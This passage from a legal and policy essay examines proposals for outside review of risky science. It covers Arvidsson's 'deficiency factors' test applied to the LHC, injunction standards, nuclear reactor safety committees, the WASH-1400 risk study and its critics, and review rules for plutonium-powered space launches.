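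Johnson prefers courts because an agency should not judge the risks of its own experiments, and because courts are independent and can make a laboratory hand over documents. In a book proposal, he writes that if an experiment destroyed the Earth, the law would be at fault, because its purpose is to keep people safe from one another. Arvidsson replies that Johnson's reasons for preferring courts support review by any outsider, which could just as well be another agency. He adds that the review should come long before a project nears completion, whereas the LHC lawsuits came when the machine was almost ready. A reader of Johnson's early blog posts also pointed out that a judge who stopped a famous project would face heavy criticism, while one who let it proceed would face none. Johnson's best answer is the practical one that courts already exist, whereas he thinks Congress is unlikely to act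 until after a catastrophe.

Arvidsson proposes that an external reviewer, preferably an international agency, check a project's safety assessment for Johnson's four weaknesses, which Arvidsson calls *deficiency factors*. If the reviewer found reasonable doubt about whether the assessment is currently reliable, it would pause the project. It would not estimate the risk, weigh costs against benefits or choose between rival theories. Arvidsson leaves the wording of the law and the design of the agency to others.

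| Reviewer | What the reviewer decides | What stops the project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal board | How serious the risk is | Undue risk to human survival | Ban |
| Science court | Which side is right about the science | A ruling for the critics | Court order |
| Generalist judge | Whether the assessment has serious weaknesses | "Serious questions" | Interim injunction |
| Treaty body | Whether the risk may be unacceptable | Reasonable grounds for concern | Regulation, or a ban until researchers know more |
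| Authority under Kohler's model law | Whether the project needs investigating | A need to investigate further | Temporary stop, or conditions |
| Reliability reviewer | Whether the assessment can be trusted | Reasonable doubt about its reliability at present | Pause |

### Why ordinary injunctions fit badly

An *interim injunction* is a court order that stops an activity until the trial. Anyone suing to stop an experiment needs one, because the trial may take years and the experiment could be over by then.

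In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Peterson applied similar tests to the LHC and found a deadlock. The end of the world is irreparable and preventing it is in the public interest, but the claimant couldn't show that the disaster was likely, and a halt would badly hurt the laboratory. Even this seems generous to the claimant, because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be *likely*, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is not, however bad extinction would be.

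Some American courts have used a looser test, under which the claimant must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply in their favour. Lower courts still disagree about how to apply *Winter*. Johnson thinks a planet-destroying black hole would easily satisfy the hardship part, but he doubts that a judge could tell whether the questions were serious. The hearing might take place ten days after the laboratory received notice, and John Ellis of CERN seemed to think the central paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other fields.

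The usual rules on expert evidence would not help the judge much either. American judges consider, among other things, whether an expert's theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. A test that proved the critics right would cause the catastrophe they fear, leaving no court to use the result. Acceptance by particle physicists proves little when the complaint is that particle physicists have misjudged their own experiment.

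English courts start from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) when deciding whether to grant an interim injunction. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried, then whether money could compensate the side that loses out in the meantime, and, if that is unclear, which course is likely to do less irreparable harm. The threshold is lower than in *Winter*, because the claimant needs only a real prospect of success. The claimant must usually promise to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves unjustified. Arvidsson suggests this promise might protect the laboratory, though very few private claimants could cover the cost of an idle collider.

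The bigger obstacle in England is that an injunction protects an existing legal right. In *Day v Brownrigg* (1878), a homeowner failed to stop his neighbour from copying his house's name, because he had no legal right to the name. A laboratory that has harmed nobody and broken no law, and that sincerely believes its experiment is safe, may not have invaded anyone's rights either. A claim for an injunction would then fail before the judge considered how much harm the experiment could cause.

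Arvidsson's standard removes the need to show that a disaster is likely or that the project has invaded a right, because the reviewer considers only whether the proponent's assessment is trustworthy. In effect, this shifts the burden to the proponent. EU environmental law similarly requires "no reasonable scientific doubt", though there the doubt is about the harm itself.

He says little about what makes a doubt reasonable, and at one point he offers Wilson's "reasonable grounds for concern" as an alternative. The two wordings could lead to different results. A reviewer might doubt any assessment because clever people make mistakes, but "grounds" means something specific that the reviewer can point to and the proponent can answer. Wilson's wording is therefore safer in a statute.

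### The four deficiency factors

*Unsettled theory* means the science behind the assessment may be wrong or incomplete. The reviewer would look at how old the theory is, how many recent papers dispute it, how long the field's earlier safety arguments lasted, and how badly past discoveries have upset them. Arvidsson follows Johnson's rule that a theory deserves more confidence the longer it survives. Without such a rule, a critic could object to any experiment by saying science has been wrong before.

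*Faulty work* covers smaller errors, such as a miscalculation, bad data or an unjustified assumption. The reviewer would count the layers of assumption, trace where the data came from, and check whether anyone independent had repeated the calculations. Errors others have already found in the assessment, or in similar ones, are evidence that more may remain.

*Credulity or neglect* refers to honest mistakes made by people who expect good news. The evidence for it lies in deadlines, how managers treat staff who raise concerns, and how the organisation responds to outsiders. Arvidsson's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that had damaged the shuttle. Managers had relied on past success instead of testing why parts were not performing as required, and staff with doubts had struggled to be heard. The investigators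 noted that in organisations with a strong safety culture, a leader who hears only agreement argues the opposing case.

To assess *bias or influence*, a reviewer would find out who chose and employed the authors, and whether an adverse conclusion would have damaged their research or careers.

Each weakness makes the others worse. A scientist whose job depends on an experiment has a strong motive to favour reassuring evidence, and a complicated assessment offers more chances to do so. An argument with thirty steps may involve thirty judgements, each of which could lean slightly in that direction. If the theory is new, few people can check those judgements, and if the organisation discourages dissent, those few may keep quiet.

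Arvidsson mostly treats evidence about the authors as a reason to look harder at their work, but he also says that a conflict of interest could by itself call an assessment into question. The first position is sounder, because a conflict makes an error more likely but doesn't show that there is one, and in a small field almost every competent author has a conflict.

### What a reviewer could have found in 2008

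Suppose a reviewer had examined the LHC's safety assessment in August 2008, a few weeks before the machine started.

When examining the theory, the reviewer would have seen that physicists had changed their main argument about black holes twice in nine years, and that the latest version relied on a paper published only that year. This new argument, based on white dwarfs, had the advantage of not depending on Hawking radiation.

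The safety assessments had a mixed record on quality. Outsiders had found errors in the RHIC papers, some of them after the collider had started running. Nobody had shown an error in the new LHC assessment, which CERN's own panel had endorsed, but Rainer Plaga's objection about the size of black holes had not been answered.

CERN's culture would have worried the reviewer more. Johnson describes a 2007 *New Yorker* article in which Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, said officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, rather than very small. In a talk at CERN in August 2008, Ellis agreed when a colleague praised him for avoiding the word "probability". Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Ellis said in the talk that he had obtained a statement in which Rees said he had never made an estimate and did not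 believe there was any risk.

CERN's caution was understandable, because the public easily mistakes an upper limit for an estimate. The episode also concerns CERN's publicity rather than its calculations. Still, an organisation that tells its staff to say "zero" makes it harder for them to express a small doubt.

The authors' interests were plain, since most of them worked at CERN.

On this record, a reviewer could have found reasonable doubt, mainly because so few of the people who had checked the assessment were independent. The obvious remedy would have been to require an answer to Plaga and to have astrophysicists without ties to CERN check the argument about stars. The plaintiffs in Hawaii had asked for four to six months to study the safety report. Soon after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units, and the machine was not ready to run again until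 November 2009, more than a year later. CERN withstood that delay, so it could have withstood a six-month pause for review.

Such a pause would probably not have made anyone safer, because the physicists' safety case was strong. Arvidsson's test would have paused an almost certainly harmless project, and the benefit would have been a more thoroughly checked argument.

### How long a pause should last

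Arvidsson would allow some pauses to last a very long time. He argues that a hundred years is short compared with the millions of years of future that extinction might destroy. Time would also help to remove the doubt, because the theory would no longer be new and more people would have had the chance to find mistakes in the assessment. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar suggestion about the LHC in 2008, in reply to a blog post by his colleague Anders Sandberg, who had suggested that the collider's benefits might justify a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Ord answered that humanity could have almost all of the benefits at less risk if physicists first spent "a decade or five" on the problem.

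Arvidsson considers several conditions for ending a pause. One is that a hundred years pass without a serious upset in the relevant theory. Another is that the reviewer reassesses the deficiency factors and no longer finds reasonable doubt. The second is much better, because the proponent can satisfy it by doing the necessary work.

The collider record gives little support for a century-long pause. Critics found the known weaknesses in the 1999 RHIC report within about six years, and physicists questioned CERN's 2003 reliance on Hawking radiation within a year. Other flaws may remain undiscovered, but the known ones were found because people looked for them. If a laboratory closed for a century, most of the people able to look would move to other subjects. A century is short compared with the future of humanity, which suggests that we could accept the wait, but not that we would learn much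 from it.

Some doubts might also never be resolved. If a law kept the LHC off until theorists had settled whether Hawking radiation and extra dimensions exist, they might never be able to, because the evidence might have to come from the LHC itself. Waiting would not remove a conflict of interest, which appointing new reviewers could fix in a few months. A sensible law would tie the length of a pause to specific tasks and require the reviewer to reconsider the pause at fixed intervals.

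### Could it stop almost any new science?

Every assessment might contain a hidden mistake, and so might each check of it. A determined critic could therefore delay almost any experiment by asking for another check.

Arvidsson responds with an experiment that he thinks would have passed review. In 2014 the CUORE collaboration cooled about 400 kilograms of copper to within a hundredth of a degree of absolute zero. For fifteen days it was the coldest cubic metre in the known universe, yet nobody seems to have written an assessment of whether this could be dangerous. Arvidsson argues that such an assessment would have passed because no theory connected cold copper with a disaster. Novelty alone can't be the test, since typing fifty random characters probably produces something that has never existed before.

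He is probably right about the copper, but his standard doesn't guarantee that result. The deficiency factors measure how likely an argument is to be wrong, but not how likely a disaster would be if it were wrong, which is the other number in Ord and colleagues' formula. A careless report on a harmless experiment would therefore fail the test as easily as a careless report on a dangerous one. The objection holds unless the law adds an entry condition, such as a published and physically possible route to catastrophe. Strangelets and black holes would have met that condition, but cold copper would not.

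### Does judging the authors replace judging the argument?

In a comment on Johnson's blog posts, James Grimmelmann wrote that a judge's opinion would be "profoundly unpersuasive" if the judge had given up on the science. Ellis likewise told *Physics World* that a court's job is "to get at the truth". Arvidsson replies that the reviewer is still looking for the truth, but by a different method.

Arvidsson's claim that the reviewer can stay out of the science is too strong, because somebody has to examine it before the pause can end. A reviewer who knew no physics could have seen that the assessment needed an independent check and ordered one. But that reviewer could not have found the errors that Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found, and could only have counted them once someone else had published them. Giddings and Mangano both had ties to CERN and produced the best safety argument in the dispute,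 so who wrote an assessment cannot by itself justify a long pause. It could still justify a short one while qualified outsiders examine the argument.

### Would a threshold produce endless litigation?

If a law applied only to existential risks, a project's proponents would argue that it could not kill everyone. Few disasters could, since survivors in remote places might rebuild. Posner foresaw "endless haggling" of this kind over which cases a science court could hear. An extinction threshold would also exempt from review a project that might kill 800 million people.

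Arvidsson replies that the law need not demand certainty, and that a chance of extinction should be enough. This answers the proponent who says that somebody might survive, but the parties could still argue over how large the chance must be. Posner's board suggests a better solution, because it would review every project in "specified areas". Lawyers would have much less to argue about if the law listed activities, such as operating colliders above a certain energy, instead of consequences. But a legislature may not foresee the next dangerous activity, so someone would need the power to add to the list.

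### Can delay cost lives?

Rees has warned that refusing an experiment has a hidden downside and that the most extreme precaution would "utterly paralyse science". Arvidsson accepts that science saves lives and may protect humanity from other disasters. He would allow an exemption for a project that offsets another existential risk, even if the project's own assessment is doubtful. He also makes the fair point that nobody urgently needed the LHC's discoveries.

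The exemption is too narrow for other fields. A laboratory working on a vaccine that might save 100,000 people would not qualify, because the disease doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Arvidsson's example of the first atomic test, in July 1945, raises the same difficulty. Some of the physicists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and he argues that a reviewer could have delayed the test, partly because Germany had already surrendered. He cites the physicists' own report, in which they called further work "highly desirable". But that report dates from 1946, and a reviewer would have had only earlier calculations. The war with Japan was still killing people, and whether a delay would have led to more deaths or fewer depends on how the bomb affected the length of the war. A reviewer who could consider only the reliability of the calculations would have had to ignore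 that question.

This objection holds for any project with urgent benefits. A law could address it by having the reviewer decide whether the assessment is reliable, and letting an elected government lift the pause if it explains in public why waiting would be worse. The objection is weak for colliders. Kent accepted that stricter risk limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he saw no defence for the view that every interesting experiment must go ahead.

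## Nuclear reactors and nuclear-powered spacecraft: standing committees and one-off panels

American nuclear law already provided for the kind of outside review that the lawyers who argued over colliders wanted. Since 1957 a standing committee of outside experts has reviewed applications to build and operate commercial power reactors in the United States. Officials have also appointed temporary panels, one to check a well-known estimate of reactor risk and others to check launches that carry plutonium into space. None of these reviewers could stop a project. Their influence depended largely on when they reported and whether the public could read their reports.

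### The warning about Fermi 1

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. It got safety advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts. The AEC created the committee in 1953, according to a compilation of the committee's reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975.

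One of the committee's first hard cases was Fermi 1, which a group of utilities wanted to build on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It would be cooled by liquid sodium and, as a fast breeder, would make more fuel than it used. Its designers, Atomic Power Development Associates, described the plant and its safety in *Description and Some Safeguard Aspects of Proposed Developmental Fast Neutron Breeder Reactor* (1955), a 124-page report dated 25 July. The committee wrote to the AEC about the project on 29 July, so its members had at most four days to read the finished report.

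They reviewed the plant again the next year, after a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted. In June 1956 they told the AEC there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. Their doubt was about the evidence, the kind of doubt Arvidsson thinks should pause a project. They did not say the plant was dangerous or estimate the risk.

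The AEC issued a construction permit in August anyway, on the condition that the company settle the open questions before applying for an operating licence. It also refused to publish the committee's letter. Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the case reached the Supreme Court as *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. The majority held that the AEC could wait until the operating-licence stage to make a definite finding on safety. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the company would have spent millions by that stage and momentum would favour it.

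Later events gave some support to both views. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the committee accepted operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of the planned power, and wanted more information before the plant went further. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a metal plate that the builders had added as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of sodium. Some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The committee had been right that people knew too little about this kind of reactor, but building first and raising the power slowly did not harm the public. That approach is safe only if the regulator is willing to refuse an operating licence for a finished plant.

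### What Congress changed in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, a leading member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, objected to the AEC's secrecy and had his remedy included in a law about insurance.

Private insurers had offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than they had ever offered for anything, and the nuclear industry wanted the government to cover damage beyond that. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter in Mazuzan and Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes the May 1956 hearings. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the reactor safeguards committee, testified that there were still "no standards by which we can judge reactors". He thought the industry could keep its good safety record with careful design, operation and maintenance, and "a good deal of luck".

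Anderson proposed a limit of $500 million on the government's share. A congressional aide had picked the figure because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion. The AEC said at the hearing that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat might cause up to $200 million of damage. A month later it sent new figures based on electrical output, which is about a quarter of a reactor's heat. For a plant of 200,000 electrical kilowatts, the size of one a utility was already planning, the damage might reach $900 million, but the proposed limit remained $500 million.

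An insurer is also a kind of external reviewer, and it loses money if it underestimates the risk. When insurers refused to cover more than $60 million, Congress could see that those with the most to lose did not trust anyone's estimate of the risk. By covering losses above that amount, the government removed this check, so it had more reason to strengthen independent safety review.

The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 set up the government cover and made the safeguards committee permanent. The regulator appoints up to fifteen members for four-year terms, and the government pays them. The committee must review every application for a permit to build a commercial power reactor or a licence to operate one. Its report becomes part of the record and is public except for any classified parts. Within about two months the committee was writing under the new rules. Its letter on a test reactor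 near Sandusky, Ohio, published as *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1957), begins by citing the section of the Act that required it.

The committee has good access to the proponent's evidence, but it can still miss problems the proponent hasn't noticed. Before writing the letter *Hallam Nuclear Power Facility* (1959), about a sodium-cooled plant in Nebraska, members met the contractor several times, read an analysis by AEC staff, and visited a prototype at Santa Susana in California. They dated the letter 25 July. The next day, operators shut the prototype down after two weeks of strange readings and then found that some of its fuel had melted.

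The committee's advice is not binding. In a letter about the Indian Point 2 plant in New York, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said that a licensing board had held a two-day public hearing, at which a local opponent spoke about possible accidents. The board then considered all the evidence, including the committee's review, and ordered the permit in 1966. Since 1957, though, a regulator who overrides the committee has had to do so publicly. With Fermi 1, the AEC had been able to override the committee without publishing the committee's warning.

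### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The regulator asks whether there is "reasonable assurance" of this, a phrase the committee had already used in the Hallam letter.

The applicant has to provide the assurance, and by default the plant cannot go ahead until the regulator is satisfied. This is the reverse of the collider cases, in which the laboratory could go ahead unless an opponent persuaded a court to stop it. But adequate protection does not mean zero risk, as a federal appeals court accepted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The court also held that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, though it may when deciding whether to demand anything more.

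The Act sets no numerical threshold for "adequate" or "reasonable". This lets the NRC demand more as engineers learn more, but nobody can say in advance how much doubt would stop a plant. The same commissioners decide how safe a reactor must be and whether the evidence shows that it is that safe. An independent committee is useful here because it can at least assess the evidence separately from the decision about how safe a reactor must be.

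### The 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which requires the NRC to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. According to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC must rewrite its rules to balance safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security.

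The White House also told the NRC to cut the safeguards committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the statute. The committee must now focus its licence reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

The president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the committee must still review each application and publish a report. But the order did not protect the time and staff needed to do this well. The committee's independence is also a concern, because the commissioners appoint its members, and in June 2025 the president dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* gives a fairly hopeful account, in which the NRC has sped up licensing while trying to keep the rigour that public confidence depends on.

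Concentrating on novelty makes some sense, because the tenth copy of a familiar design needs less attention than the first sodium-cooled one. But the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, began with a stuck valve in a conventional reactor. Someone also has to decide what is noteworthy before the committee has reviewed the design.

Supporters of the order can point out that only two of the reactors that American regulators have approved since 1978 have entered commercial service. The owners of those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied for licences in 2008 and received them in 2012. Construction then ran about seven years late, and the second reactor did not enter service until 2024. An 18-month limit on licensing would have saved roughly two and a half years, but it would not have shortened the longer delay in construction.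 Cutting back the committee's review would save even less time, because the review is only one part of licensing.

### How the Reactor Safety Study produced its numbers

By the early 1970s, the AEC wanted a numerical estimate of the risk from reactors. Hendrie (1979), who then chaired the NRC, told Congress that work on the Reactor Safety Study began in 1972 to help the AEC advise on renewing the Price-Anderson Act. Some staff were uneasy about the attempt, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that one official, Hanauer, wondered whether they should dare to try before they "really know how".

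The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission ran it from day to day.

No large commercial reactor had melted down, so the team could not count past accidents and used two kinds of diagram instead. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

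Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the fuel will then melt unless the emergency cooling works. The emergency system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

But both pumps use the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The chance that the emergency system fails is therefore about 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³, or 1.1 × 10⁻³. Multiplying by the frequency of pipe breaks gives the frequency of this route to a melted core:

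10⁻³ × 1.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Adding up the frequencies of all the routes to a melt gives the *core-melt frequency*. Most of the risk in the example comes from the shared power supply, and an analyst who forgot it would underestimate the core-melt frequency by a factor of eleven. Engineers call the failure of several systems for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. Two safety arguments that share a premise can fail together in the same way.

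Rasmussen's team examined thousands of routes in two real reactors. For each possible release of radioactivity, they then worked out how many people it would reach, using weather records and census data. These were the main results:

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
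| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which put the core-melt frequency between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. According to the executive summary, a meteor was as likely to kill 1,000 people in an American town as 100 reactors were. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later cancers, which a meteor would not cause. According to the same summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year could also cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades.

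### What Lewis's group found

The NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Critics in Congress disagreed, and in March 1977 Representative Morris Udall asked for a review group that included people who had criticised it. The NRC agreed to a somewhat different review, and in July set up a group of seven under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

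The group's independence was imperfect. Saul Levine, who had run the study and by then directed the NRC's research, was the first to ask Lewis to serve. A month before the group reported, another member, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of Levine's office. But the NRC had deliberately chosen critics and defenders of the study, as well as people with no previous involvement. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

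The Risk Assessment Review Group's task was mainly a reliability review. After taking evidence for a year, the group assessed the study's method separately from its numbers (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). It judged event and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. The study under review had already led engineers to fix the valve problem that contributed most to the core-melt risk in one type of reactor. One member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was far below what experience had so far ruled out.

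The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated core-melt frequency was too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of five was too small. They declined to offer their own factor. In an interview for *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis repeated that he had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had misjudged the risk itself.

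Their clearest example was a calculation of how often three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail to work. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail with a probability of

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

If instead one failure in a hundred affects every rod, the probability is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, a million times higher than the first answer of 10⁻¹². Rasmussen's team multiplied the two answers, took the square root, and reported 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They considered the lower figure absurd and thought the team should have given a range instead of a single number.

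Evidence from real reactors provided a check on the estimate for the whole shutdown system. During a test at a German reactor, staff had found the system inoperable because a plastic coating on its new relays had not set properly. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues calculated a failure rate four to five times higher than the one in WASH-1400. WASH-1400's estimate was much better than the method used to produce it, partly by luck.

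Lewis and colleagues also found many smaller faults in the team's work. The team had studied two reactors and applied the results to a hundred, though many of the others lacked a safety feature that cut one kind of risk tenfold. It had probably given too little weight to fires, earthquakes and human error as causes of accidents. Other faults made reactors look more dangerous. The team had hardly allowed for operators improvising their way out of trouble, as they had during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. It had also smoothed some of its figures in a way that raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called the smoothing "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

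The study was also very hard to check, because it was nearly a foot thick and readers struggled to follow any calculation from beginning to end. About 90 people and organisations had commented on the draft, but the team had ignored or evaded some of the good criticisms. Lewis and colleagues also blamed the critics, because serious comments had been lost among "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Faced with both kinds of comment, some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and kept defending the control-rod calculation. A review law could ease this problem by letting anyone comment but requiring answers only to comments that identify a particular error.

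### What the NRC withdrew

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. It told staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and to find out which past decisions had relied on them. Staff could send out the study only with a copy of the review. Hendrie told Congress that the NRC would keep using the method where the data were good enough.

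No reactor closed as a result. The NRC had licensed the reactors by checking their designs against engineering rules, so their licences did not legally depend on the risk estimate. The review therefore caused little disruption, but it came late, and the NRC took more than three years to withdraw its official endorsement.

Two months later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. As with the ammonia plant, the experts ranked the dangers more accurately than they measured them.

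The accident is also weak evidence about the study's estimate of core-melt frequency. By then, American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the frequency was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1 in 40, and even at the top of the study's range it was only about 1 in 8. But very little radioactivity escaped, which is what the study had predicted for most core melts.

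The nuclear industry thought the reviewers had been too harsh. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, said that Lewis had found little that its own 1975 reviews had not already covered. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that WASH-1400 had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It also found the error bars 13 times too small, which is close to the Lewis committee's finding that they were "greatly understated". *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) describes an EPRI report that accepted only that the bounds were perhaps understated. Both sides thought the stated uncertainty might be too small, but nobody outside the study had the power to make its team widen it before publication.

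The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted earlier on the successor study. When its staff issued a draft in 1989, the commission asked for a formal peer review because it expected the results to influence its policy on severe accidents.

### Plutonium on a rocket

Spacecraft that travel too far from the Sun for solar panels often run on the heat of decaying plutonium. If the rocket explodes or the craft falls back to Earth, some of the plutonium could escape. In 1964 an American navigation satellite failed to reach orbit, and about a kilogram of plutonium burned up in the atmosphere. Engineers later designed containers meant to survive such accidents.

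Under a presidential directive of 1977, each major launch of a nuclear-powered spacecraft had its own interagency panel of experts, mainly from the defence department, the energy department and the space agency NASA. The panel read the project's safety analysis and wrote a separate safety evaluation for the White House, doing its own calculations where it thought them necessary. The panel could not stop the launch, but the launch needed approval from the president or the president's science office.

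The best-known case is Cassini, a Saturn probe that carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. It was due to launch in October 1997 and swing past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed. NASA put the chance of an accidental re-entry during that pass at less than one in a million. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), opponents challenged NASA's environmental impact statement in the federal court in Hawaii, which later dismissed the collider case. The judge refused to stop the launch, and Cassini passed the Earth safely and explored Saturn until 2017.

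Late review is very disruptive for a launch like this. The planets line up for only a few weeks, so a short pause could delay the mission by a year or more, or force it onto a slower route. Opponents who sue just before a launch are therefore asking a judge to impose a large and certain setback because of a small and uncertain risk. The same doubts would cause much less disruption if a reviewer raised them while engineers were still designing the spacecraft.

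### Limits, tiers and a board with a narrower task

In August 2019 President Trump replaced the old process with a memorandum known as NSPM-20, published as the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019). It sets limits on the probability of an accident that would expose "any member of the public" to radiation:

| Dose from an accident | Highest probability |
|---|---|
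| More than 25 millirem but less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 rem to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Most people receive more than 25 millirem from natural sources in a year. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?* compares a dose of 5 to 25 rem to 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans.

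The limits are guidelines that mission planners should "seek to ensure" are met, as appropriate. They also apply to the dose one person receives, so an accident that gave one person 30 rem counts the same as one that gave 10,000 people 30 rem each. The safety report must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem. The memorandum sets no limit on that number, but a law about catastrophic risk would need to set one.

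Each launch falls into one of three tiers, which decide how closely officials examine it:

| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who approves a government launch | Board review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A smaller amount of radioactive material | Head of the agency sponsoring it | Not required |
| II | More material, a reactor using low-enriched uranium, or at least a 1 in a million chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem | Head of the agency sponsoring it | Required |
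| III | A reactor using any other nuclear fuel, or at least a 1 in a million chance of a dose above 25 rem | The president, or usually the president's science office for non-military launches | Required |

The threshold between "smaller" and "more" is 100,000 times a standard quantity that international transport rules set for each radioactive substance, and Cassini carried far more than that.

The tiers require greater scrutiny well before a launch reaches the limits. A mission with a 1 in 500,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem is comfortably within the guideline, yet it needs a board review and the president's approval. This margin allows for some error in the safety analysis. But the probabilities that decide the tier come from that same analysis. If it understated the risk of a small mission, the mission could stay in Tier I and no board would look for the mistake. The amount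 of material and the type of fuel are better triggers, since an official can check them without relying on a risk estimate.

The new Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board has members from six departments and agencies, including NASA, and the NRC joins when appropriate. The board must judge the quality of the safety analysis and identify significant gaps, but it is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis". This is almost exactly the reliability review that Arvidsson proposes. The board starts work once the mission has a basic design, and it must tell the agency about any gaps before the safety report is finished. A mission can reuse an earlier safety analysis of the same power system if it stays within the conditions that analysis covered.

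These changes should save time and money, and they let engineers fix problems while doing so is still cheap. But the board may never rerun a suspicious calculation. Lewis and colleagues could expose the flaw in the control-rod estimate with a few lines of arithmetic, but a fault in a computer model would take more work to find. Members who have advised on an analysis from the start may also find it hard to criticise the final version.

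The board reports to the head of the agency that wants to launch. The agency head must consider the board's findings but may go ahead without fixing the gaps, subject to the president's approval in Tier III. The agency head can also restrict which members take part on national security grounds. The memorandum limits the probability of an accident but sets no limit on uncertainty in the analysis, so an agency could meet every limit on paper with a report that the board considers poor.

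## High-containment laboratories: reviews required by Congress and prompted by lawsuits

In 2009, Congress set stricter terms for an animal disease laboratory in Kansas than those that govern nuclear launches. It withheld the construction money until the Department of Homeland Security had assessed the risk at the site and outside scientists had evaluated that assessment. This closely resembles the reliability review that Arvidsson proposes, but differs greatly in what followed from a bad result. Residents in Boston forced a similar review by suing, but construction had already begun. For research that may make pathogens more dangerous, federal officials have used their control over grants.

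### A laboratory among the cattle

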